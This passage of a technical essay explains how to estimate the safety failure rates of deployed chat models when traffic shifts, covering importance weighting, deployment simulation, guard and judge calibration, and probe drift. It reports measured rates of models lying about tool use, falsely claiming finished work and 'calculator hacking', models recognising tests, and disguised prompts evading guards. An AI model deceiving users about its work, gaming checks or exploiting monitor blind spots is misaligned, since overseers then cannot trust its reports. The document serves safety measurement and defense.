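Under covariate shift, $p(u=1\mid x)$ is the same in the reference and deployment traffic. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ turns the deployment failure rate into an average over reference traffic:

$$R_{\text{dep}}=\sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,p(u=1\mid x)=\sum_x p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,w(x)\,p(u=1\mid x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

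The operator estimates the weight $w(x)$ for each labelled reference case, multiplies the case's result (0 or 1) by its weight, and averages over all cases.

In the running example, 10% of harmful requests were in languages other than English. Suppose harmless requests had the same mix, and the service then becomes popular abroad, raising the share to 40% for both. The operator can see the increase in the logs without knowing which requests are harmful. Each English case gets a weight of $0.6/0.9\approx 0.67$, and each case in another language gets a weight of $0.4/0.1=4$.

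| Harmful requests in the reference data | Cases | Unsafe responses | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 9 | 0.67 | 600 | 6 |
| Another language | 100 | 11 | 4 | 400 | 44 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | | 1,000 | 50 |

The failure rate among harmful requests rises from 2% to 5%. Harmful requests are still 1% of turns, so unsafe responses rise from 20 to 50 per 100,000 turns. The model answers any given message as it did before, but both of the operator's claims ("at most 2%" and "at most 20 per 100,000") are now false.

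This calculation uses only the language of each message, so it assumes the failure rate within each group is unchanged. If the reference cases in other languages were mostly French and the new users write mostly in Swahili, 5% could be far too low.

With only two groups, the operator can count messages to get the weights. For richer inputs, *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a common shortcut of training a classifier to guess whether an input came from the reference or the deployment traffic. If the two samples are the same size, the odds that an input came from deployment equal its weight. For example, 10 in 100 reference messages and 40 in 100 deployment messages are not in English, so a non-English message has an 80% chance of coming from deployment, or odds of 4 to 1, which match the weight of 4 above. If the samples differ in size, the operator multiplies the odds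 by $n_{\text{ref}}/n_{\text{dep}}$.

### What uneven weights cost

A weighted estimate is noisier than an unweighted one because it relies heavily on a few cases. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times 0.67^2+100\times 4^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{400+1{,}600}=500.$$

So the 1,000 labelled harmful requests carry about as much information as 500 drawn directly from the new traffic.

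Even 500 is too high here, because the formula considers only how uneven the weights are, and in this example the heavily weighted cases are also the most likely to fail. Of the 50 weighted failures, 44 come from 11 real ones. If chance had produced 8 or 14 failures in that group, the estimate would have been 3.8% or 6.2%. The margin of error is about the same as for 300 fresh cases.

The effective sample size falls quickly when the reference data contain few examples of what later becomes common. If only 1% of the labelled requests had been in other languages, each of them would have needed a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would have been 61. An operator who expects to expand abroad can prepare by labelling 500 requests of each kind. For the new traffic, requests in other languages then get a weight of 0.8 and the rest get 1.2, which gives an effective sample size of 962.

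### Inputs with no precedent

Importance weighting requires $p_{\text{ref}}(x)>0$ wherever $p_{\text{dep}}(x)>0$, which means that every kind of input in deployment must also occur in the reference traffic. This is called the support condition, because the support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish four cases in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. Importance weighting can work when the two supports match or when the reference support is wider. It can fail when the deployment support is wider or when the two only partly overlap.

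A new product, tool or language can easily break the condition. Suppose the chat service adds a web browser and 5% of harmful requests now use it. The reference data contain no such requests, and the failure rate for the other 95% is still 2%. The overall failure rate is then

$$0.95\times 2\%+0.05\,f_{\text{new}},$$

where $f_{\text{new}}$ is the failure rate for requests that use the browser. Since $f_{\text{new}}$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate could be anything from 1.9% to 6.9%, or 19 to 69 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns. Importance weighting nevertheless returns a single number. It gives 1.9%, as if browser requests never failed.

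The weights should average 1 over the reference data. Here they average 0.95, the share of deployment traffic that the reference data cover, which warns that some traffic is missing. However, researchers often rescale the weights to average 1 because this makes the estimate less noisy. Rescaling removes the warning and changes the estimate to 2.0%, which would be right only if browser requests failed as often as the rest.

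The remedy is to label some of the new traffic, as Fang and colleagues do when training classifiers. They split the new data by whether the old data cover it, then use importance weighting for the covered part and labelled new examples for the rest. The chat service could have reviewers label a sample of browser requests to measure $f_{\text{new}}$.

Taken literally, the support condition fails for almost any language model, because long conversations rarely occur twice word for word. Differences that don't matter for safety can still ruin the weights. If the system prompt includes today's date, for example, every deployment input differs from every reference input, so all the reference cases get a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem and point out that leaving the irrelevant feature out of the weights solves it. *A review of domain adaptation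 without target labels* (2019) suggests reading "support" as the regions where a distribution puts most of its probability. This is more practical, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as similar.

### Weights for long texts

Chen and colleagues let people who know the application decide which changes to correct for. Users of their method write "slicing functions", yes-or-no rules that sort the data into slices, such as whether a review contains the word "not". The method then compares how common each slice is in the two datasets. For a chat service, the rules might ask whether a message is in English, whether it has an attachment and whether the model can use a browser. When the slices fully captured the shift, the method's estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard importance weighting. However, the method cannot correct for changes that the slices don't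 capture.

Alternatively, a classifier can find the differences in embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four guard models. The system used conformal prediction, giving each input a set of plausible labels meant to include the true label 90% of the time. After a shift, it used importance weights to adjust the size of these sets.

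For three of the four guards (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), the method gave all 300 labelled reference cases the same weight, so it did not adjust for the new traffic. These guards' embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, enough for a simple classifier to separate so few reference cases from the new ones perfectly. The classifier therefore gave every reference case a weight close to zero, which the software raised to its minimum of 0.1.

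This failure triggers no error message. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally look ideal. If the same thing happened to the chat service and its software rescaled the weights, the software would report the old failure rate of 2% while the true rate was 5%.

Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On public jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's rules), this raised the share of sets containing the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 and 85 respectively, so even the weights that worked relied on few cases. At 64 dimensions ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and at 128 both models' weights did.

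A control experiment suggests that much of the problem is overfitting. Leong split ordinary, unshifted data at random into two groups and trained a classifier on Text-Moderation's embeddings to tell them apart. Although there was no real difference between the groups, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data. It did no better than chance on new data. Before using a classifier's weights, an operator can check for this by testing the classifier on inputs it wasn't trained on.

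The gains of 33 and 20.5 points are weaker evidence than the collapse. All of Leong's labelled reference cases were harmless and all the shifted cases were harmful, so the test combined a covariate shift with a complete change in the share of harmful requests. Leong acknowledges this and notes that the diagnosis of the collapse does not depend on it. It is not yet known whether 32 dimensions would be enough for an ordinary change in traffic.

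Even perfect weights give the wrong answer if $p(y\mid x)$ has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* demonstrates this with a classifier that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. The researchers estimated its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, after two simulated changes. When customers' activity really fell, importance weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. In both cases the data showed more inactive customers, but after the fault many of them were not really inactive. The chat service would have the same problem if its language detector began to label short English messages as Dutch.

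### Confidence in place of weights

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate from its confidence, without using weights. Suppose a guard is wrong on 8% of reference inputs. The operator finds the confidence level below which 8% of those inputs fall, say 0.7. If 15% of deployment inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate in deployment is 15%.

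The method tacitly assumes that the same threshold would also match the error rate on the new traffic. Because it uses no labels from deployment, the operator cannot check this. In tests mostly on images, the method was usually two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but it did worse when the new data contained unfamiliar groups. On one set of photographs of living things, its average error was 4.2 percentage points when the shifted photographs showed the same kinds as the training data, and 11.4 points when they showed new kinds.

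Attackers can break the assumption deliberately. Leong checked 22 harmful prompts to which an automated search had added text designed to fool a guard. For 20 of them, the guard's estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe fell from at least 95% to at most 1%. The guard was wrong but very confident, so average thresholded confidence would count these cases as correct.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

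Importance weighting keeps the model fixed and adjusts for new traffic. Before a release, a developer has the opposite problem, with plenty of traffic from the old model but no record of how the new one would respond to it. Williams and colleagues deal with this by deployment simulation, the method described earlier in which the new model writes the next reply in old conversations. Their forecast is

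$$\hat R=\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(u=1\mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the traffic of the previous model and $p_{\text{new}}(u=1\mid x)$ is the new model's probability of an unsafe response. Since the new model actually answers and a judge labels the answers, nobody has to assume that it behaves like the old one. But the forecast does assume that users will keep sending the same mix of conversations. It applies no weights.

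The study's data on whether models can recognise tests suggest that reweighting the results of ordinary safety tests would probably not work as an alternative. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format. If a classifier can separate tests from real traffic this well, the support condition is close to failing, and reweighting is unlikely to make the tests match real traffic.

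The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They call the part of a conversation up to the chosen user message a prefix. The new model wrote one reply to each prefix, because preliminary experiments with several turns had not noticeably improved the forecasts. GPT-5 then judged the replies using fixed instructions for each of 20 categories. Eleven categories covered harmful content, such as extremism, hate and help with violent crime. The other nine mainly covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work.

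These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns:

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. The forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled.

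### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates.

The main hypothesis was that simulation would predict rates more accurately than simply assuming they would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support it ($p=0.66$). Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, partly because many rates hardly changed between the two models and the no-change forecast was already close. Simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

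The scoring rule also gives a few common misbehaviours a lot of influence. Simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and won by almost as much on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the better average. I therefore don't think the failed test shows that simulation is useless, but it does show that a developer should compare any such forecast with last month's rate.

The next test compared simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Simulation did better in six of nine categories ($p=0.047$), down from eight before the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They found the error after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmatory.

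Finally, they predicted that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 turns. An automated audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

### Traffic or environment?

The total error of a forecast is the product of two ratios, which Williams and colleagues could separate because they ran GPT-5.4 on both old and new prefixes:

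$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{forecast}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{simulated rate, new prefixes}}}_{\text{environment mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{simulated rate, new prefixes}}{\text{simulated rate, old prefixes}}}_{\text{prefix shift}}.$$

Prefix shift is the covariate shift, since both simulated rates use the same model and the same simulation. Prefix shift never exceeded the 2.5-fold error mentioned earlier. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment mismatch there must have been at least eightfold. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both ratios were close to 1.

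This split is the study's most useful result for safety claims because it suggests that developers can reduce the largest errors by making the simulation more realistic. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came mainly from generating replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem because a browser or code repository can return something different from what it returned in the original conversation.

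Under the definitions used here, some of this "environment" error is arguably covariate shift too. A model that uses tools reads their output before writing its final answer, so that output is part of its input. The prefix does not contain this output, so an operator who compared only prefixes would miss a change in it.

To simulate tools more realistically, the researchers had another language model imitate them, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and picked which was real. It picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model lacked these resources.

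### How old can reference traffic be?

Traffic can change while a model is deployed. For the three earlier models, Williams and colleagues also compared failure rates from week to week. The median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. A failure rate measured in a model's first weeks can therefore be out of date before the next model is released.

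Some of this variation comes from OpenAI, which updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment. A new system prompt is a change in $x$, so it counts as covariate shift here, but a new filter would change the answering system itself. The weekly rates cannot separate these causes. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

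Forecasts can also be tested with older traffic, such as the public WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old. Averaged over GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The difference is surprisingly small for chats that old. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

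Some errors were much larger than the average. In their companion analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is too wide a range for most numerical safety claims. WildChat forecasts were least accurate in the categories closest to agentic tasks, and the support condition helps explain why. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and hardly any involved tools. Reweighting could make the few long conversations count for more, but it could not add the missing tool use.

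Rare failures are hard to forecast even from recent traffic. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and correcting for the bias. This is the same idea as labelling extra non-English requests in the running example. Oversampling can help with rare failures only if the old traffic contains the kinds of conversation that cause them.

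The same limit is why the researchers warned about sudden jumps in what a model can do (its "affordances"). If a new model can work alone for a day, for example, users will give it tasks they never gave its predecessor, and old conversations won't show how it handles them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulating Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers send different traffic.

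In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI says it had to pause internal use of a new model after a series of incidents. It then built tests from the failures it had observed, and it now recommends that evaluations match real use in both the length and the mix of tasks.

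## When the share of harmful requests changes

Suppose that, in the running example, misusers arrive from a rival service and raise harmful requests from 1% to 3% of turns. They ask for the same things as the existing misusers, in the same mix of languages, so this is a pure label shift.

| Per 100,000 turns | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Unsafe responses | 20 | 60 |
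| Failure rate among harmful requests | 2% | 2% |

The per-request claim, "at most 2% of harmful requests get an unsafe response", is still true, but the bound in the per-traffic claim, "at most 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns", is now too low by a factor of three. Since $R=\pi f_1$ in this example, the operator could recompute the rate if it knew the new share of harmful requests. Without labels, it has to estimate that share from other data in the logs, such as a guard's flags.

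### What a flag means at different base rates

Suppose the service has a guard with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 90% of harmful requests and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. A label shift changes neither figure, because each is a rate within one class. It does change the guard's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Writing $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity,

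$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c)}.$$

The share $\pi$ is also known as the base rate or prevalence.

| Harmful share of turns | Correct flags per 100,000 turns | False flags | Flag rate | Precision | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1.09% | 8.3% | 10 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1.89% | 47.6% | 100 |
| 3% | 2,700 | 970 | 3.67% | 73.6% | 300 |

When harmful requests triple, the guard's precision rises from 47.6% to 73.6%. A team that checked only the flagged requests would see an improvement, even though three times as many harmful requests were getting past the guard.

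A detector's precision tends to be much higher on test sets than in use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session 87.9% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If half were attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%. The AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

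The detector's precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. With attacks still at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks changed. This changes $p(x\mid h=0)$, which pure label shift assumes is fixed.

False positives also distort estimates of how common a rare problem is. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies by having a language model label a daily sample. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false and the measured rate is almost double the true one. Missed violations matter less, because a labeller that finds 90% of violations undercounts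 them by only a tenth.

The failure rate in the running example is even lower. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. When 20 of every 100,000 responses are unsafe, it flags about 118. After the label shift, 60 are unsafe and it flags about 154, so the measured rate rises by only 30% even though the true rate has tripled.

### Recovering the share from the flag rate

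If the operator knows the guard's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate $q$. Flags come from harmful requests that the guard catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

$$q=\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect screening test. After the shift, the guard flags 3.67% of turns, so

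$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.0367+0.99-1}{0.90+0.99-1}=\frac{0.0267}{0.89}=3\%.$$

Multiplying by the known failure rate of 2% gives 60 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns. The operator has recomputed the per-traffic rate without labelling any new traffic. The 12.1% estimate in the dual-use example came from the same formula, with the ambiguous prompt as the flag.

The calculation assumes label shift, which keeps $s$ and $c$ fixed. It also needs an accurate value for specificity, because most flags are false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the operator estimated specificity from 1,000 labelled harmless requests. A true specificity of 99% would produce about 10 false flags, but the sample could contain 6 or 14 by chance. The estimated share would then be 3.4% or 2.6% instead of 3%. If the true share were 0.1%, 14 false flags would make the estimate negative.

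Labelling more harmless requests reduces this error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate rule for dividing a labelling budget between harmful and harmless requests. For this guard, at a flag rate of 3.67%, the rule gives about eight harmless requests for every harmful one.

### Several kinds of harmful request

Black box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues developed, extends the correction to any number of labels. It treats the classifier as a black box and uses only its outputs. Let $C$ be the confusion matrix, in which $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the guard gives label $i$ to an input whose true label is $j$. If $\boldsymbol q$ lists the share of inputs given each label and $\boldsymbol\pi$ lists the true shares, then

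$$\boldsymbol q=C\boldsymbol\pi,\qquad \hat{\boldsymbol\pi}=C^{-1}\boldsymbol q.$$

Suppose the guard can tell requests for phishing emails from requests for self-harm methods. With the labels in the order harmless, phishing and self-harm, its results after the shift might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.96330\\0.02235\\0.01435\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&0.10&0.10\\0.005&0.85&0.05\\0.005&0.05&0.85\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\pi_{\text{harmless}}\\\pi_{\text{phishing}}\\\pi_{\text{self-harm}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

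Adding the last two rows gives the total flag rate of 3.67%, so harmful requests again make up 3% of turns. Subtracting the last row from the one above it gives $0.008=0.8\,(\pi_{\text{phishing}}-\pi_{\text{self-harm}})$, so phishing's share of turns is 1 percentage point higher than self-harm's. Phishing is therefore 2% of turns and self-harm 1%.

Labeling each category of harmful request separately can change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 1% of phishing requests and 3% of self-harm requests. The reference traffic contained equal numbers of each, so the average failure rate was 2%. If every 100,000 turns of new traffic include 2,000 phishing requests and 1,000 self-harm requests, the service produces 50 unsafe responses. The two-label calculation gives 60 because it assumes that the mix of harmful requests has stayed the same. With separate labels, the operator only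 needs the mix within each category to stay the same.

The guard can be inaccurate and have unreliable confidence scores, because Lipton and colleagues require only the usual conditions for label shift and an invertible confusion matrix. The matrix has no inverse if, for example, the guard responds to phishing and self-harm in exactly the same way. Rare categories are also a problem. For a perfect classifier, their bound on the squared error in the ratio of new to old shares has a term proportional to the inverse square of the smallest share in the reference data, so halving that share quadruples the term.

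Lipton and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, the label shares change if and only if the distribution of the guard's outputs changes. So an operator can detect a label shift by comparing flag rates, which is much easier than comparing long texts.

### When harmful requests also change in kind

Now suppose that harmful requests rise to 3% and the people sending them also learn to disguise them. The guard's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, while its specificity stays at 99%. The flag rate is

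$$0.03\times 0.60+0.97\times 0.01=2.77\%,$$

and the operator, still using the old sensitivity, gets

$$\hat\pi=\frac{0.0277-0.01}{0.89}\approx 2.0\%.$$

The estimate misses half of the increase. An operator using the old failure rate of 2% would report 40 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns when the true figure is at least 60, assuming that the disguised requests are no easier for the model to refuse. The guard misses 1,200 harmful requests per 100,000 turns, up from 100 before either change.

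If sensitivity fell further, to about 31%, the increase would be hidden, because the guard would flag 1.89% of turns, the same share as when harmful requests were 1% of traffic. The operator would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the per-traffic claim was no longer valid. This doesn't contradict the theorem about flag rates, which assumes label shift. That assumption fails here because the requests within the harmful class have changed.

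People who reword their requests after a refusal cause this kind of change, because they keep the wordings the guard is worst at catching. A lower flag rate could therefore mean either fewer harmful requests or better-disguised ones. To tell which, the operator has to re-estimate the guard's sensitivity with a labelled audit of recent traffic.

A small share of unfamiliar inputs adds only limited error to some estimators. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, studies a maximum-likelihood method, which chooses the label shares that best explain the new inputs. It can use a classifier's full probabilities, whereas the method above uses only the classifier's final labels. Lecestre proves that if a small share of inputs comes from outside the known classes, the extra error depends on that share and not on what the inputs contain.

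This protection is weaker when the class of interest is rare. If disguised requests make up 1% of traffic, they contaminate only a small part of the whole dataset, but they account for a third of all harmful requests in this example.

### Correcting a judge

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that labels responses. Lee and colleagues compare five ways of estimating a true rate from a judge's labels. All but the raw rate use a calibration set, a smaller collection of examples that humans have also labelled. The methods rely on different assumptions about what the calibration set and the new traffic have in common.

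The table shows each method's estimates for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity when the true rate is 3%. One calibration set has 1% positives and the other has 50%.

| Method | What has to hold | Estimate with 1% positives | Estimate with 50% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the judge's raw rate | The judge's rate equals the true rate | 3.67% | 3.67% |
| Report the calibration set's rate | The share of positives is the same in both datasets | 1.00% | 50.00% |
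| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error is the same | 2.78% | 8.17% |
| Conditional calibration | A given verdict from the judge is equally likely to be right | 1.85% | 12.47% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity are the same | 3.00% | 3.00% |

Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate on the new data and adds the average gap between human and judge labels in the calibration set. That gap depends on the base rate, because the judge makes different mistakes on positives and negatives. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge's rate is too high by

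$$(1-c)-(2-s-c)\,\theta.$$

If the operator subtracts this excess as calculated at the calibration set's rate, $\theta_{\text{cal}}$, the estimate at the deployment rate, $\theta_{\text{dep}}$, has a bias of $(2-s-c)(\theta_{\text{cal}}-\theta_{\text{dep}})$. With the balanced calibration set, the bias is $0.11\times 47$, or 5.17 percentage points, which is larger than the rate the operator wants to measure.

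Conditional calibration fails for a related reason. It reuses the judge's precision, the probability that a flagged response is unsafe, and the guard example showed how much precision changes with the base rate.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations that held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Of the four methods that use calibration data, only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased. Lee and colleagues consider such a mismatch likely in practice, since people often build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes and then keep them fixed while new test data arrive.

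They also acknowledge that a judge's error rates can change with the length or style of the response, or with the type of prompt. In that case, they suggest estimating the error rates separately for each group, such as short and long responses, and combining the corrected results.

### The price of resisting label shift

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the Rogan-Gladen correction against their own method, which learns from calibration data what true label to expect at each judge score. They used 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses for which people had chosen the better one, picking response A about half the time. When they changed response A's share in the calibration data to 30% or 70%, their method was off by about 14 percentage points in one direction or the other. The correction was off by less than 0.7 points on average.

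Without a shift, Landesberg and Narayan's method did better than the Rogan-Gladen correction, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points compared with 3.2. In a separate comparison, its confidence intervals were about nine times narrower. The result under label shift is more convincing because Landesberg and Narayan are reporting a weakness of the method they recommend.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise partly because it reduces the judge's detailed scores to yes or no. It also divides by $J=s+c-1$, a measure of the judge's quality known as Youden's $J$, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by $1/J$. That factor is 1.12 for the judge in the table and 10 for a judge with $J=0.1$.

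*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a weak judge can make comparisons between models badly misleading. In one test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates once and used them to correct both models' results. The corrected estimates put Gemma 33.0 points behind Qwen with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges' raw labels also put Gemma behind, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points.

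Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With the weaker judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so one set of error rates couldn't describe both. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to show which model was better. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, also calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points. A developer that reuses a judge's old error rates to compare the safety of a new model with its predecessor also risks a confident wrong answer.

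Estimating the rate of rare failures requires an exceptionally accurate judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which a corrected judge gives a less variable estimate than having humans label the same number of randomly chosen responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 99% when the true rate is 1%, and reach about 99.98% when 20 in 100,000 responses are unsafe. None of the judges in their main test, which used human votes between pairs of responses, met the condition even for common outcomes, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

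If an operator can draw calibration examples from current traffic, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. If the calibration set is old or artificially balanced, the Rogan-Gladen correction is safer, provided the judge is accurate and its error rates still apply.

### Weighting benchmark failures by prevalence

Per-traffic rates also depend on which kinds of harmful request are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary outcomes such as pass or fail. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often that category occurs in real use:

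$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence figures from WildChat. The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to their inputs.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
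| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives different results for the last two categories, about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but these don't follow from its formula. The error reverses the order of the two categories but doesn't affect the main point. The benchmark failure rates for self-harm and violence differ by a factor of about nine, while the weighted figures differ by a factor of more than 100.

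Applying the per-traffic formula category by category makes label shift easy to handle. If phishing requests double, the operator updates one prevalence figure and keeps the same benchmark results. However, the weighting is valid only if the benchmark's prompts resemble what real users send in each category. Prompts that testers wrote to be difficult would make the estimate too high. The formula also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, even though a model can answer a question about self-harm safely without refusing.

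The result is a frequency and doesn't measure harm. Requests for help with a biological weapon may be extremely rare, but a failure on one would still matter. Yu and colleagues recommend assessing severity separately.

### When an update changes the guard

A guard's error rates can change even when the traffic doesn't. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model and set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probes or their thresholds.

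Across 18 such comparisons, covering 16 public model updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on it would have passed every update. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

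In the comparison where the false-positive rate fell, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, sensitivity also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator might welcome fewer false alarms without noticing that the guard now missed most harmful prompts.

Such changes can make a prevalence estimate badly wrong. In the comparison with the largest increase, sensitivity also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. If harmful requests stayed at 1% of traffic, the flag rate would rise from about 1.4% to 15.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would then give a harmful share of 38%. For the Mistral update that made the guard more permissive, it would give a negative share.

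A similar problem arises when providers update the language models used as labellers. Dobi and colleagues use a fixed version where possible and test the labeller against expert-labelled examples. In their comparison, models differed by double-digit margins in how many violations they found.

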